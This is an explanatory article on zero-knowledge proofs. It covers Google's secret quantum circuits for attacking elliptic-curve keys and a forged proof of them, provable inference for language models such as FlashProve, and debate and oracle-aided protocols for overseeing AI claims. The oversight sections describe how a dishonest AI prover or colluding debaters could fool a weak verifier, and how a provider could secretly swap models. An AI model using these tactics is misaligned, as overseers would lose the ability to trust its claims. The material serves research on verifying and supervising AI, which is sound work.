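The owner of a Bitcoin address has a private key, a secret number $k$, and a public key, the curve point $[k]$. Finding $k$ from $[k]$ is a discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm can solve on a large enough quantum computer. The attack's two main requirements are qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. The number of qubits determines how large the machine must be, and the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

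Most of the attack consists of repeatedly adding points on the curve. Google's proof covers a circuit for one addition, and the resources needed for the whole attack can be calculated from it. The team had two circuits, one designed to save qubits and the other to save gates.

| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Qubits, whole attack | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
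| Saves qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Saves gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,450 | 70 million |

All these figures are upper limits. The attack has to process 512 binary digits, and it handles them 16 at a time, which makes 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three, leaving 28. Each addition also needs about 197,000 Toffoli gates to look up points in a table. For the first circuit, the total is

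$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 196{,}608) \approx 81 \text{ million},$$

which the team rounded up to 90 million. The lookups need 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191.

Among earlier designs, the one with the fewest Toffoli gates needed about 200 million of them and about twice as many qubits. The qubits in the table are logical qubits, each made from hundreds of physical ones to correct errors. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run their attack. If it did half the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through. The proof does not cover these estimates, which depend on hardware that nobody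 has built.

### Testing a circuit that nobody can see

An addition circuit on its own rearranges bits much as an ordinary computer does, so an ordinary program can simulate it one input at a time. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and does the following.

1. It publishes a hash of the circuit, which commits Google to that circuit.
2. It generates 9,024 random-looking test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
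3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks the answer.
4. It checks that the circuit stays within the stated limits. For Toffoli gates it uses the average number across the tests, since the circuit skips some gates on some inputs.

Google ran this program in a zkVM called SP1 and published a Groth16 proof that the program had finished without error. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the irony that a large enough quantum computer could forge this proof.

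The second step uses the Fiat–Shamir idea to generate the test inputs from a hash of the circuit, so changing a single gate changes all of them. If Google had known the inputs in advance, it could have designed a circuit that worked only on those.

A circuit that fails on 1 input in 1,000 would pass 9,024 random tests with probability $0.999^{9024}$, or about 0.0001. Passing would be fairly convincing in a live test, but the Fiat–Shamir transformation lets a cheat try repeatedly in private. The cheat could get new tests by making a harmless change to the circuit, such as adding two gates that cancel out, and would probably find a version that passes within about 8,000 tries.

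Babbush and colleagues claim only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs passes with probability at most about $1/2^{130}$, which is too small for repeated attempts to help. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a 1% error rate. Even if each of the 28 additions gave wrong results for 1% of the values, at most 28% would be wrong at the end, and the attacker could run the algorithm again.

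Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that Google's paper does not spell out this last step, and that the proof would not catch a mistake elsewhere in the attack. The firm, a cryptography consultancy, called the evidence strong but not conclusive. It still advised all its clients to design new systems to resist quantum computers, because acting too late would be much worse than acting too early. The proof and Google's reputation thus influenced the firm's advice even though nobody outside the team had seen the circuits.

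### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

In April, Trail of Bits published a proof for an addition circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit cannot exist, because the remaining gates cannot perform multiplication. The proof still passed Google's original verification, and nobody could have distinguished it from a genuine one.

The fault was in the program that checked the circuits. To save time, it did not fully check the format of its input, so a malformed circuit could perform Toffoli operations that the program did not count. The program also accepted some operations that a quantum computer cannot perform. The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli operations. As with the flaw in OpenVM's pairing library, the proof system was not at fault.

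Google repaired the program and issued new proofs. According to its publication record, the paper by Babbush and colleagues first appeared on 30 March and the repaired version on 15 April, two days before Trail of Bits published its forgery. Between those dates, no one could tell from the proofs whether the discovery was real or forged. The flaw never showed Google's claims to be false, and the new proofs restored the evidence for them.

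Keegan Ryan, who made the forgery, found the errors because Google had released the checking program with clear instructions. The program has to be public, because a proof that an unknown program accepted a circuit would establish nothing about the circuit. According to Trail of Bits, zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in compilers, proof systems and the people who write them rather than in scientific experts. Anyone relying on Google's first proof had to trust code that nobody had yet tried hard to break.

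### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published two comparable circuits. The first uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and the second uses 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. Each uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's limit and roughly a tenth fewer gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the design and reports that the circuits passed 10,000 random tests. He also released the code, so anyone can repeat the tests or look for improvements.

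*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) cautions that Google published only upper limits, so its circuits may use fewer resources than the table suggests. It also notes that different teams count gates differently.

Schrottenloher took his main idea from an earlier paper by Google's researchers. Adding points requires division modulo a large prime, which circuits usually do with Euclid's algorithm. To divide by 5 modulo 17, for example, the algorithm first divides 17 by 5, which gives 3 with remainder 2, and then 5 by 2, which gives 2 with remainder 1. The idea is to record only the quotients, 3 and 2, and replay them on another pair of numbers. To divide 4 by 5, the replay starts with 0 and 4. Subtracting 3 times 4 from 0 gives −12, or 5 modulo 17, and subtracting 2 times 5 from 4 gives −6, or 11. This is correct because $5 \times 11 = 55$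 leaves remainder 4. The real circuits use a binary version of the algorithm. Separating the recording from the replaying saves qubits and avoids several multiplications.

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement for Google, had expected somebody to make this connection. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he congratulates Schrottenloher on being the first to match Google's circuits and puts the delay between the publication of the proofs and Schrottenloher's preprint at almost exactly two months. Counted from 30 March, the delay is 63 days, and Ivezic (2026) gives the same figure in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

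Bischoff writes in the Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but no known publication of a matching circuit fits that figure. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint on saving qubits in the same calculation that appeared within days of Google's announcement, but it used a different method. The forgery came after about two and a half weeks and did not reveal Google's circuits. Two months is therefore the better-supported figure for how long it took someone to publish an equivalent. The idea itself may have stayed secret for less time, since someone may have worked it out earlier without publishing it.

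### Gidney's case against the method

Gidney originally wanted to publish the circuits. He accepted the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise and thought it was worth trying, but in June he concluded for three reasons that researchers should publish openly.

- Announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought the publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
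- Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. The statistician George Dantzig once solved two open problems because he thought they were homework.
- A proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten if they want the secret. Gidney thought this would be a serious danger once quantum computers could carry out the attack.

The first and third reasons apply to any announcement that withholds a method, with or without a proof. The second reason is stronger when there is a proof, because rivals no longer have to wonder whether the claim is true. The published limits also gave rivals a target.

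An open contest called ECDSA.Fail shows how much effort such a target can attract. More than a hundred people took part, many using AI agents, and each could build on the others' circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the best entry had a product of qubits and Toffoli gates less than half of Google's. Because the contest set an easier task, they adapted the entry for use in Shor's algorithm. The adapted circuit has 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, both below Google's limits. But it gave the right answer in only 99.8% of 100,000 tests. It would be expected to fail about 17 of Google's 9,024 tests, and Google's program allows no failures.

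The rapid reproduction is weak evidence about how long a better-kept secret would last, because Google had already published the key idea. It does show how hard it is to tell whether a secret is safe, since a team has to consider everything it has already published as well as what it leaves out of the new paper. Open circuits also turned out to be more useful to defenders, who could now study the design and estimate how far the computing resources needed for the attack might fall. Justin Drake, who co-wrote Google's paper, later called the episode "academic censorship with ZK", according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*.

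### The statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they too were withholding discoveries about cryptography. In a joint statement that both published (Anthropic, 2026), they report that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

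The statement contains no zero-knowledge proof or other evidence that an outsider could check. It does not name an affected algorithm or give a measure of how much easier an attack has become, and the companies are not publishing their methods or exact timelines. Chowdhary (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say AI-discovered cryptography flaws pose no immediate threat*, notes that the statement also describes no independent verification.

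Outsiders do have some indirect evidence. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which issued two notices on 2 December. According to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries a significant threat in the other. Both companies are also bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously, but it does not let anyone else judge how serious the weaknesses are.

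Whether the companies could have offered a proof depends on what they found. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete break is easy to check, because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers real keys. The companies could keep the method secret by asking a sceptic for new public keys and returning the matching private ones. A modest speed-up of an attack that is still too slow to run is harder to demonstrate, and may require a machine-checked mathematical proof. Experts would then have to confirm that the theorem expresses the right claim.

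In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack put a system in use at risk. The companies disclosed less about the December discoveries than even a zero-knowledge proof would have. Such a proof hides the witness but not the claim, so a useful one would have had to name the algorithm and state how far the attack weakens it.

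## Proving which neural network produced an answer

A customer who sends a prompt to a commercial language model cannot see which model replies. The provider might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker on the server might alter the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that the quality of the text is an unreliable guide to whether this has happened. The customer could check by rerunning the model, but that requires its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights secret.

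The weights can serve as the witness in a zero-knowledge proof. The provider publishes a commitment to them and later proves, "I know weights that match this commitment, and running the model with them on this input gives this output." Running a trained model is called inference, so researchers call this provable inference.

Such a proof establishes which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is true. If the model gets a date wrong, the provider can still prove that the date came from the model. The proof also doesn't reveal whether the provider withheld other answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a developer could ask fifty times whether some software is safe, keep the one favourable reply, and attach a valid proof to it.

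The commitment identifies a particular set of weights, but it doesn't show that an auditor tested those weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that an auditor's test results may no longer apply if the provider has since modified the model. The auditor therefore needs proofs during the tests, under the same commitment that customers later use. The proofs must also cover everything the model read as input. Otherwise a provider could secretly instruct the model to recommend a sponsor's products, and the right weights would produce a misleading answer.

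### Turning a neural network into equations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by matrices, which are tables of weights, and applies other functions between these multiplications.

The first difficulty is rounding. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice, one 4 at a time, gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add in a different order from one run to the next, but a proof needs one exact rule. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers with fixed rounding rules.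 The converted model differs slightly from the original and may occasionally produce a different word.

Multiplying matrices accounts for most of the computation in running the model, but proving that it was done correctly takes relatively little computation. Suppose a layer's weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and its input is (4, 5). The output is (13, 15), because $2 \times 4 + 1 \times 5 = 13$ and $0 \times 4 + 3 \times 5 = 15$. To check this modulo 17, the verifier picks random multipliers, say 3 and 2.

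1. Combining the outputs gives $3 \times 13 + 2 \times 15 = 69$, or 1 modulo 17.
2. Combining the rows of weights in the same way gives (6, 9), and $6 \times 4 + 9 \times 5$ is also 69.

A false output such as (14, 15) would give 72, or 4 modulo 17. In a real system, the verifier doesn't have the weights, so the prover uses the sum-check protocol to reduce the second step to a claim about one value of a polynomial that encodes the weights. The prover then uses the commitment to prove that value. It handles a similar claim about the input by moving to the previous layer.

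Multiplying a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights by the lists for 1,024 tokens takes about 26 billion multiplications. Combining the rows, the tokens and the outputs takes only about 35 million, although the numbers being multiplied are larger. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, runs about 2,000 sum-checks for one inference.

Rounding, exponentials and other non-linear steps don't reduce to sums of products so easily. For these, the prover and verifier share a table of every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose a step halves a number and rounds down. The table for the inputs 0 to 3 contains the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The prover commits to the pairs it used and to how often it used each row of the table. The verifier then picks a random number to turn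 each pair into a single number, and another, $\gamma$, to check that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\gamma - a_i} = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{\gamma - t_k},$$

where the $a_i$ are the pairs used, the $t_k$ are the rows of the table and $m_k$ is the number of times row $k$ appears.

Suppose the verifier picks $\gamma = 10$ and turns each pair $(z, y)$ into $z + 5y$, so the table becomes 0, 1, 7 and 8. If the prover halved 2 twice and 3 once, both sides equal $1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2$, which is 4 modulo 17. If the prover falsely claims once that half of 2 is 0, that pair becomes 2 instead of 7, and the left side changes to 13. The prover has already committed to its counts, so it can't adjust the right side to match. *DeepProve*, an open-source system, combines sum-checks with lookups of this kind.

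*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, handles the commitment to the weights by using the fact that Reed–Solomon codes preserve sums. Suppose the code turns one row of weights into the line $2 + 3x$ and another into $1 + 5x$. With the random multipliers 4 and 2, the combined line should be $10 + 5x$ modulo 17. At position 3, the two rows have the values 11 and 16, and both $4 \times 11 + 2 \times 16$ and $10 + 5 \times 3$ equal 8 modulo 17. A prover who uses other weights gets a different combined line, which can agree with the right one at no more than one position.

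Revealing 11 and 16 would leak something about the weights, so the FlashProve-Next prover makes this comparison inside another zero-knowledge proof. The verifier learns which positions the prover compared but not the values there. Each proof uses fresh masking, so secrecy doesn't weaken as the provider answers more requests. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

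### FlashProve

FlashProve is the most detailed test of these methods on a large model. Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released it in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The team included Chiesa, Fenzi and Weissenberg, who had worked on the proximity gaps that hash-based proofs rely on.

The FlashProve prover was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Anyone can download these weights, so the test had no real secret to protect. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use one of them for each token, along with a block that all tokens share, so only about 17 billion weights are active for any token. The prover works only on those, but it also has to prove that the model chose the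 right experts, without revealing which ones.

The provider first spends about 39 minutes making the commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once and an 18.78 MB proof for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one, and needs no GPU. The proofs are hash-based, so they need no trusted setup.

Anthropic's headline figure for proving speed is about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. According to a Chinese account by 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, the technical report bases this figure on 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, proved together in about 223 seconds. But each proof in the main test checked only one token of the reply, the first after the prompt, by showing that the model gave it the highest score. The other tokens were mostly input.

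In another test, the proofs checked every token of the reply without taking measurably longer, but the speed falls to about 39 tokens a second if only reply tokens are counted. A single request takes about 58 seconds, or roughly 17 tokens a second by the original count. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that running 64 requests at once reached 123 tokens a second, although according to FlashProve's own guide that setting is unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

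Proving takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. The test compared it with vLLM, a standard program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving 24 requests took 72 times as long as vLLM, and 94 times as long as vLLM at its highest tested load. As 孙 explains, these ratios cover only the stage in which vLLM processes the prompt. Generating a reply one token at a time takes more GPU time per token than processing the prompt, so the ratio may be lower for services that mostly generate text. A provider with 1,000 GPUs doing work like the test's would need about 72,000 to 94,000 more GPUs to prove all of it.

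#### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the team wrote the main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) as proofs in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers. One is a slow program in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Most of the systems in which OtterSec found missing hash inputs appear to have had weaker protection than this. But the tests don't prove that the two programs always agree, so a cautious customer can run the Lean version.

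Pogorelec also reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code, as with the translated Orchard circuit. The prover has no machine-checked proof. An error in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the model's weights, so the provider has the most reason to inspect it.

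#### Limits

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, about two pages of text, whereas people often give current models whole books or large programs. It also proves the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model. A provider that serves a floating-point version may be unable to prove an honest answer, so it would have to serve the whole-number version it committed to.

The proof comes after the reply, so the customer does not have to wait for it. But an attacker's message may already have done its damage by the time a proof fails to appear. For example, if the attacker has used replies to smuggle out secret data, a later check cannot undo the leak.

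The cap on length also limits one of Anthropic's suggestions, which is to prove that a model tried something and failed. Before releasing a software update, a developer might prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. With the present cap, that would take at least 977 requests. One H100 could prove them in about two and a half hours, but the proofs would fill 18 GB and take more than four and a half hours to check. The model also could not consider more than two pages at once, which would make it hard to search a large program well.

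Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

### Comparison with other systems

Proofs for language models have developed quickly. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which proved an inference by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reduced the time for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. An open-source system called VerInf produced a proof for Maverick before FlashProve did.

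| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | Under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion weights | Ordinary processor | Under 25 seconds |
| 2025 preprint | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | One processor core | 150 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Maverick, 400 billion weights | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
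| FlashProve | Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |

Proof sizes vary even more. A zkLLM proof is under 200 kilobytes, about a hundredth the size of a FlashProve proof, partly because zkLLM uses elliptic curves instead of hash trees. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores.

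DeepProve is harder to place in the table because its developers present it mainly as a system for proving a whole inference, from the first layer to the choice of the next token. It works with GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2.

These figures don't give a fair ranking. The models differ in size by a factor of hundreds, and even size is misleading, because Maverick uses only 17 billion weights per token, not many more than the model in zkLLM's test. Some of the times are for one token and others for a thousand, and the tokens may be input or output. The hardware ranges from one processor core to a data-centre GPU. 杨 reports that FlashProve is 5,500 times faster than earlier methods, which is roughly the result of comparing its batches on an H100 with VerInf's single run on a desktop machine. The improvement is real, but these numbers don't show how much of it comes from better proofs.

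Companies are working on the same problem. According to noze, a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, along with a system that handles 16,000 tokens, also using whole-number arithmetic. The company described its speed measurements, taken on a single H100, as early results.

Another approach, used in *NanoZK* (2026), is to make a separate proof for each layer, so that many machines can work on different layers at once. A chain of hashes links the proofs. Checking all the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. The verifier must also check the chain, since otherwise a dishonest prover could combine valid proofs from two different runs.

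### Cheaper checks

A provider doesn't have to prove every reply. It could keep records and let customers demand proofs for a random sample afterwards. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 100 random demands would have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. The extra computation falls in proportion to the sample. But this only discourages frequent cheating, because an attacker who tampers with one important reply will probably escape detection.

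*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling within a single inference. The provider puts a record of the whole calculation into a hash tree. The verifier then asks the provider to reveal entries along randomly chosen paths and checks that they are consistent with each other. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

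Such a record lacks the encoding that a PCP uses to spread an error across many entries. If the verifier checks 1% of the entries, it will miss a single false one about 99% of the time. Replacing the whole model would cause errors almost everywhere and be easy to catch, but a small change in the right place might alter an answer undetected. The opened entries also reveal part of the calculation, which a full zero-knowledge proof would hide.

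If the verifier has the weights, it can rerun a sample of the requests. This needs software that always adds numbers in the same order, which slows the model by a few percent. The provider must show the verifier its weights, so this method suits an inspector in a guarded facility better than a customer.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from methods that let a provider run a model on a prompt it cannot read, and adds checks to them. The checks take little computation, but computing on hidden data is slow, so the approach best suits customers who already want to hide their prompts. The possible attacks depend on which method hides the data.

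Hardware attestation is the main alternative to all these methods. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement about the software and weights it has loaded. This takes far less computation than a SNARK, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody with physical access has extracted the key. Soundness depends on how well the chip is engineered to resist tampering, and the provider usually keeps the chip on its own premises.

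### Proofs about training and computing power

A developer might also want to prove how it trained a model. The statement would be that a given training program, run on data matching one commitment, produces weights matching another. The witness includes the data and all the intermediate weights. Training takes much more computation than answering a prompt, and every step depends on the one before. If the proof took 72 times as much GPU time as training, 10,000 GPUs that trained a model in three months would need another 18 years to produce it.

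One design from 2026 tries to make this practical for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

1. Before training, the developer commits to a specification of the run.
2. During the run, observers record the traffic between the machines.
3. The machines commit to their intermediate results in hash trees as they go.
4. The developer then uses a zkVM with built-in support for common floating-point formats to prove that the results follow from the specification.

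The zkVM checks the arithmetic the machines actually used, so nobody has to convert the model to whole numbers. The recorded traffic ties the proof to a physical event, since a mathematically consistent record could otherwise describe a calculation done elsewhere. The designers argue that the high overhead of training proofs comes from present methods and is not fundamental. That is plausible given how much inference proofs have improved, but FlashProve's overhead shows how much further it would have to fall.

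Even a perfect training proof would not show that the data was accurate, legally obtained or free of material planted to cause bad behaviour, because a commitment only fixes which bytes went into the model. The developer could prove that the data contains nothing from a given list, but this would not rule out problems that nobody thought to list. The developer could also train on text written by a larger, undeclared model. The proof would then correctly show a modest amount of computing, although much of the model's ability came from the larger model's training.

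Hardware raises a similar problem for governments that want to limit how fast AI advances. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help enforce a rule under which companies may use certain chips to serve existing models but not to train stronger ones. A company would submit proofs of the inference it had done. As 孙 notes, these would show that the inference took place but not that the company did no training at the same time. A proof establishes only the minimum amount of computing the company did. To work out the most it could have done beyond that, inspectors would have to know how many chips the company has, how much each can do, and that the proven work ran on those chips and not on others. A proof contains none of this information, so inspectors would need to count chips, monitor networks and measure power use, and to trust their instruments.

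## Theorems on checking AI claims that depend on outside judgement

A proof of inference can show that a particular model wrote an answer, but the reader usually wants to know whether the answer is right. If the claim is mathematical, a program can check the model's proof. For many other claims, some of the evidence has to come from outside the computer. Suppose an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to be sure the conclusion is justified, but the employee does not want to hand over the records. No program can settle whether the records support the conclusion, so a physician has to judge.

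The example comes from Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız's *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026). They treat the AI system as the prover and the employer as the verifier, and ask how much of the theory of zero-knowledge proofs still holds in this setting.

### Programs that ask outside questions

An oracle-aided computation is a program that can send questions to something outside it and use the answers, without seeing how the answers come about. Theorists call the outside source an oracle, whether it is a physician, a laboratory test, the web or a random function. The prover's claim is that there is a witness $w$ for which

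$$D^f(x, w) = 1,$$

where $D$ is the program, $f$ is the oracle and $x$ is the public conclusion. In the example, $w$ is the medical records, and $x$ is "fit to work at heights" together with the employee's identity. The program $D$ puts the medical questions to the physician and accepts if the answers support $x$.

In another example from the same paper, $w$ is the structure of a new drug molecule and $f$ is a laboratory test of its properties. To run the test, a prospective business partner would need a sample of the molecule, which it could analyse to discover the structure.

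The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argues that a theorem about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when both parties can consult such an oracle. The team reasons that the verifier will often be a person, who can be asked questions but cannot be written out as a network of additions and multiplications. The team calls this requirement a heuristic, and it matters less where an ordinary program can check the answer.

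Many of the strongest results about interactive proofs do not relativise, meaning that they can fail once programs may consult an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this is true of both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem. The sum-check protocol shows why. In the earlier example, the verifier finished by computing $g(3,5)$, although the sum covered only inputs of 0 and 1. It could do this easily because $g$ had a formula. If the four values had been a physician's verdicts on four cases, the verifier could not have asked the physician about case (3,5), because there is no such case. It could fit a polynomial to the verdicts, but it would need all four of them, and with 40 variables it would need more than a trillion.

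### Why a short check can miss a lie

A person acting as the oracle has limited time, so the verifier should make far fewer oracle queries than the full computation does. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no single-prover protocol can achieve this for every oracle-aided computation.

For example, a program might ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions and accept if the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer reverses the result. Suppose the true number of yeses is odd, so the claim is false, and the protocol has the verifier ask only 100 questions.

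1. The cheating prover picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and pretends that its answer is the opposite of the true one.
2. It then follows the honest prover's instructions, using the false answer wherever that question comes up.

With this one change the number of yeses is even, so the prover sends the messages an honest prover would send if the claim were true. If the answers are random, the messages don't reveal which question was altered, and the verifier asks about it with probability at most 10%. If it doesn't ask, it sees exactly what it would see for a true claim, so the cheat succeeds about 90% of the time.

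More rounds of conversation do not help, since the verifier can still ask only 100 questions. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power does not help either, because a cheating prover does hardly more work than an honest one. Barbara and colleagues show that the number of questions the verifier must ask is roughly proportional to the number asked in the computation. But the theorem concerns the worst case, in which one answer can decide the result and the answers follow no pattern. Researchers have avoided this limit by adding a second prover or by restricting the computation or the oracle.

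### Debate between two provers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check. One AI system argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a much weaker verifier decides between them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having experts read the whole contract each time the model needs feedback in training would be far too expensive.

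1. The first debater writes out every step of the argument that the contract is sound, including the answers it expects from the human expert.
2. The second debater names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step alone, asking the expert if necessary. The first debater wins if the step is right, and the second wins if it is wrong.

In the example with 1,000 questions, the second debater points to the altered answer, and the verifier needs to ask only one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the computation is. If the problem takes $T$ steps to solve, the honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ steps, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also extend the result to experts who may answer the same question differently on different days, and they checked the main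 theorem for that case in Lean. The debaters must predict what the expert would say, but only the real expert's answer decides the debate.

The guarantee requires the first debater to be honest if the claim is true and the second to be honest if it is false. Two copies of one model might both favor the false answer, and the second could then object to a correct step instead of the false one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider the honesty assumption potentially unrealistic. They also object that the two models need equal abilities and the right incentives.

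The theorem addresses part of this criticism, since an honest debater that can carry out the computation beats even a much stronger dishonest one. But it does not show that training will produce an honest debater. It also requires an argument whose steps careful people could judge, a limitation that Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, a dishonest debater may present a long chain of reasoning whose flaw the other side can't find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

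### Random checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues do without a second prover by restricting the computation. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 customer complaints and claims that most of them are about billing. Only a person can judge what a complaint is about. If the true share is 70%, changing 1% of the verdicts doesn't affect the result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a false answer may change which questions come next, and the definition requires the output to stay the same even then.

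One of their protocols combines a hash tree with random checks.

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree for the list.
2. Using Kilian's method, it gives a short proof that it knows a list with this root and that the program accepts when it receives these answers.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

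The second step shows that the conclusion follows from the listed answers, but not that the answers are true. The third step tests a sample of them. If more than 1% of the answers are false, each check misses them with probability below 0.99, so 460 checks all miss them with probability below

$$0.99^{460} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. If 1% or fewer are false, the checks may well miss them all, but a 1%-robust computation gives the right output anyway. The same 460 checks are enough for 10,000 complaints or 10 million. Chen and colleagues themselves use $2/\varepsilon$ checks, or 200 in this case, which miss with probability up to about 13%.

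The soundness proof extracts the whole list by rewinding the prover, which shows that the prover was committed to one list before it learned which entries the verifier would pick.

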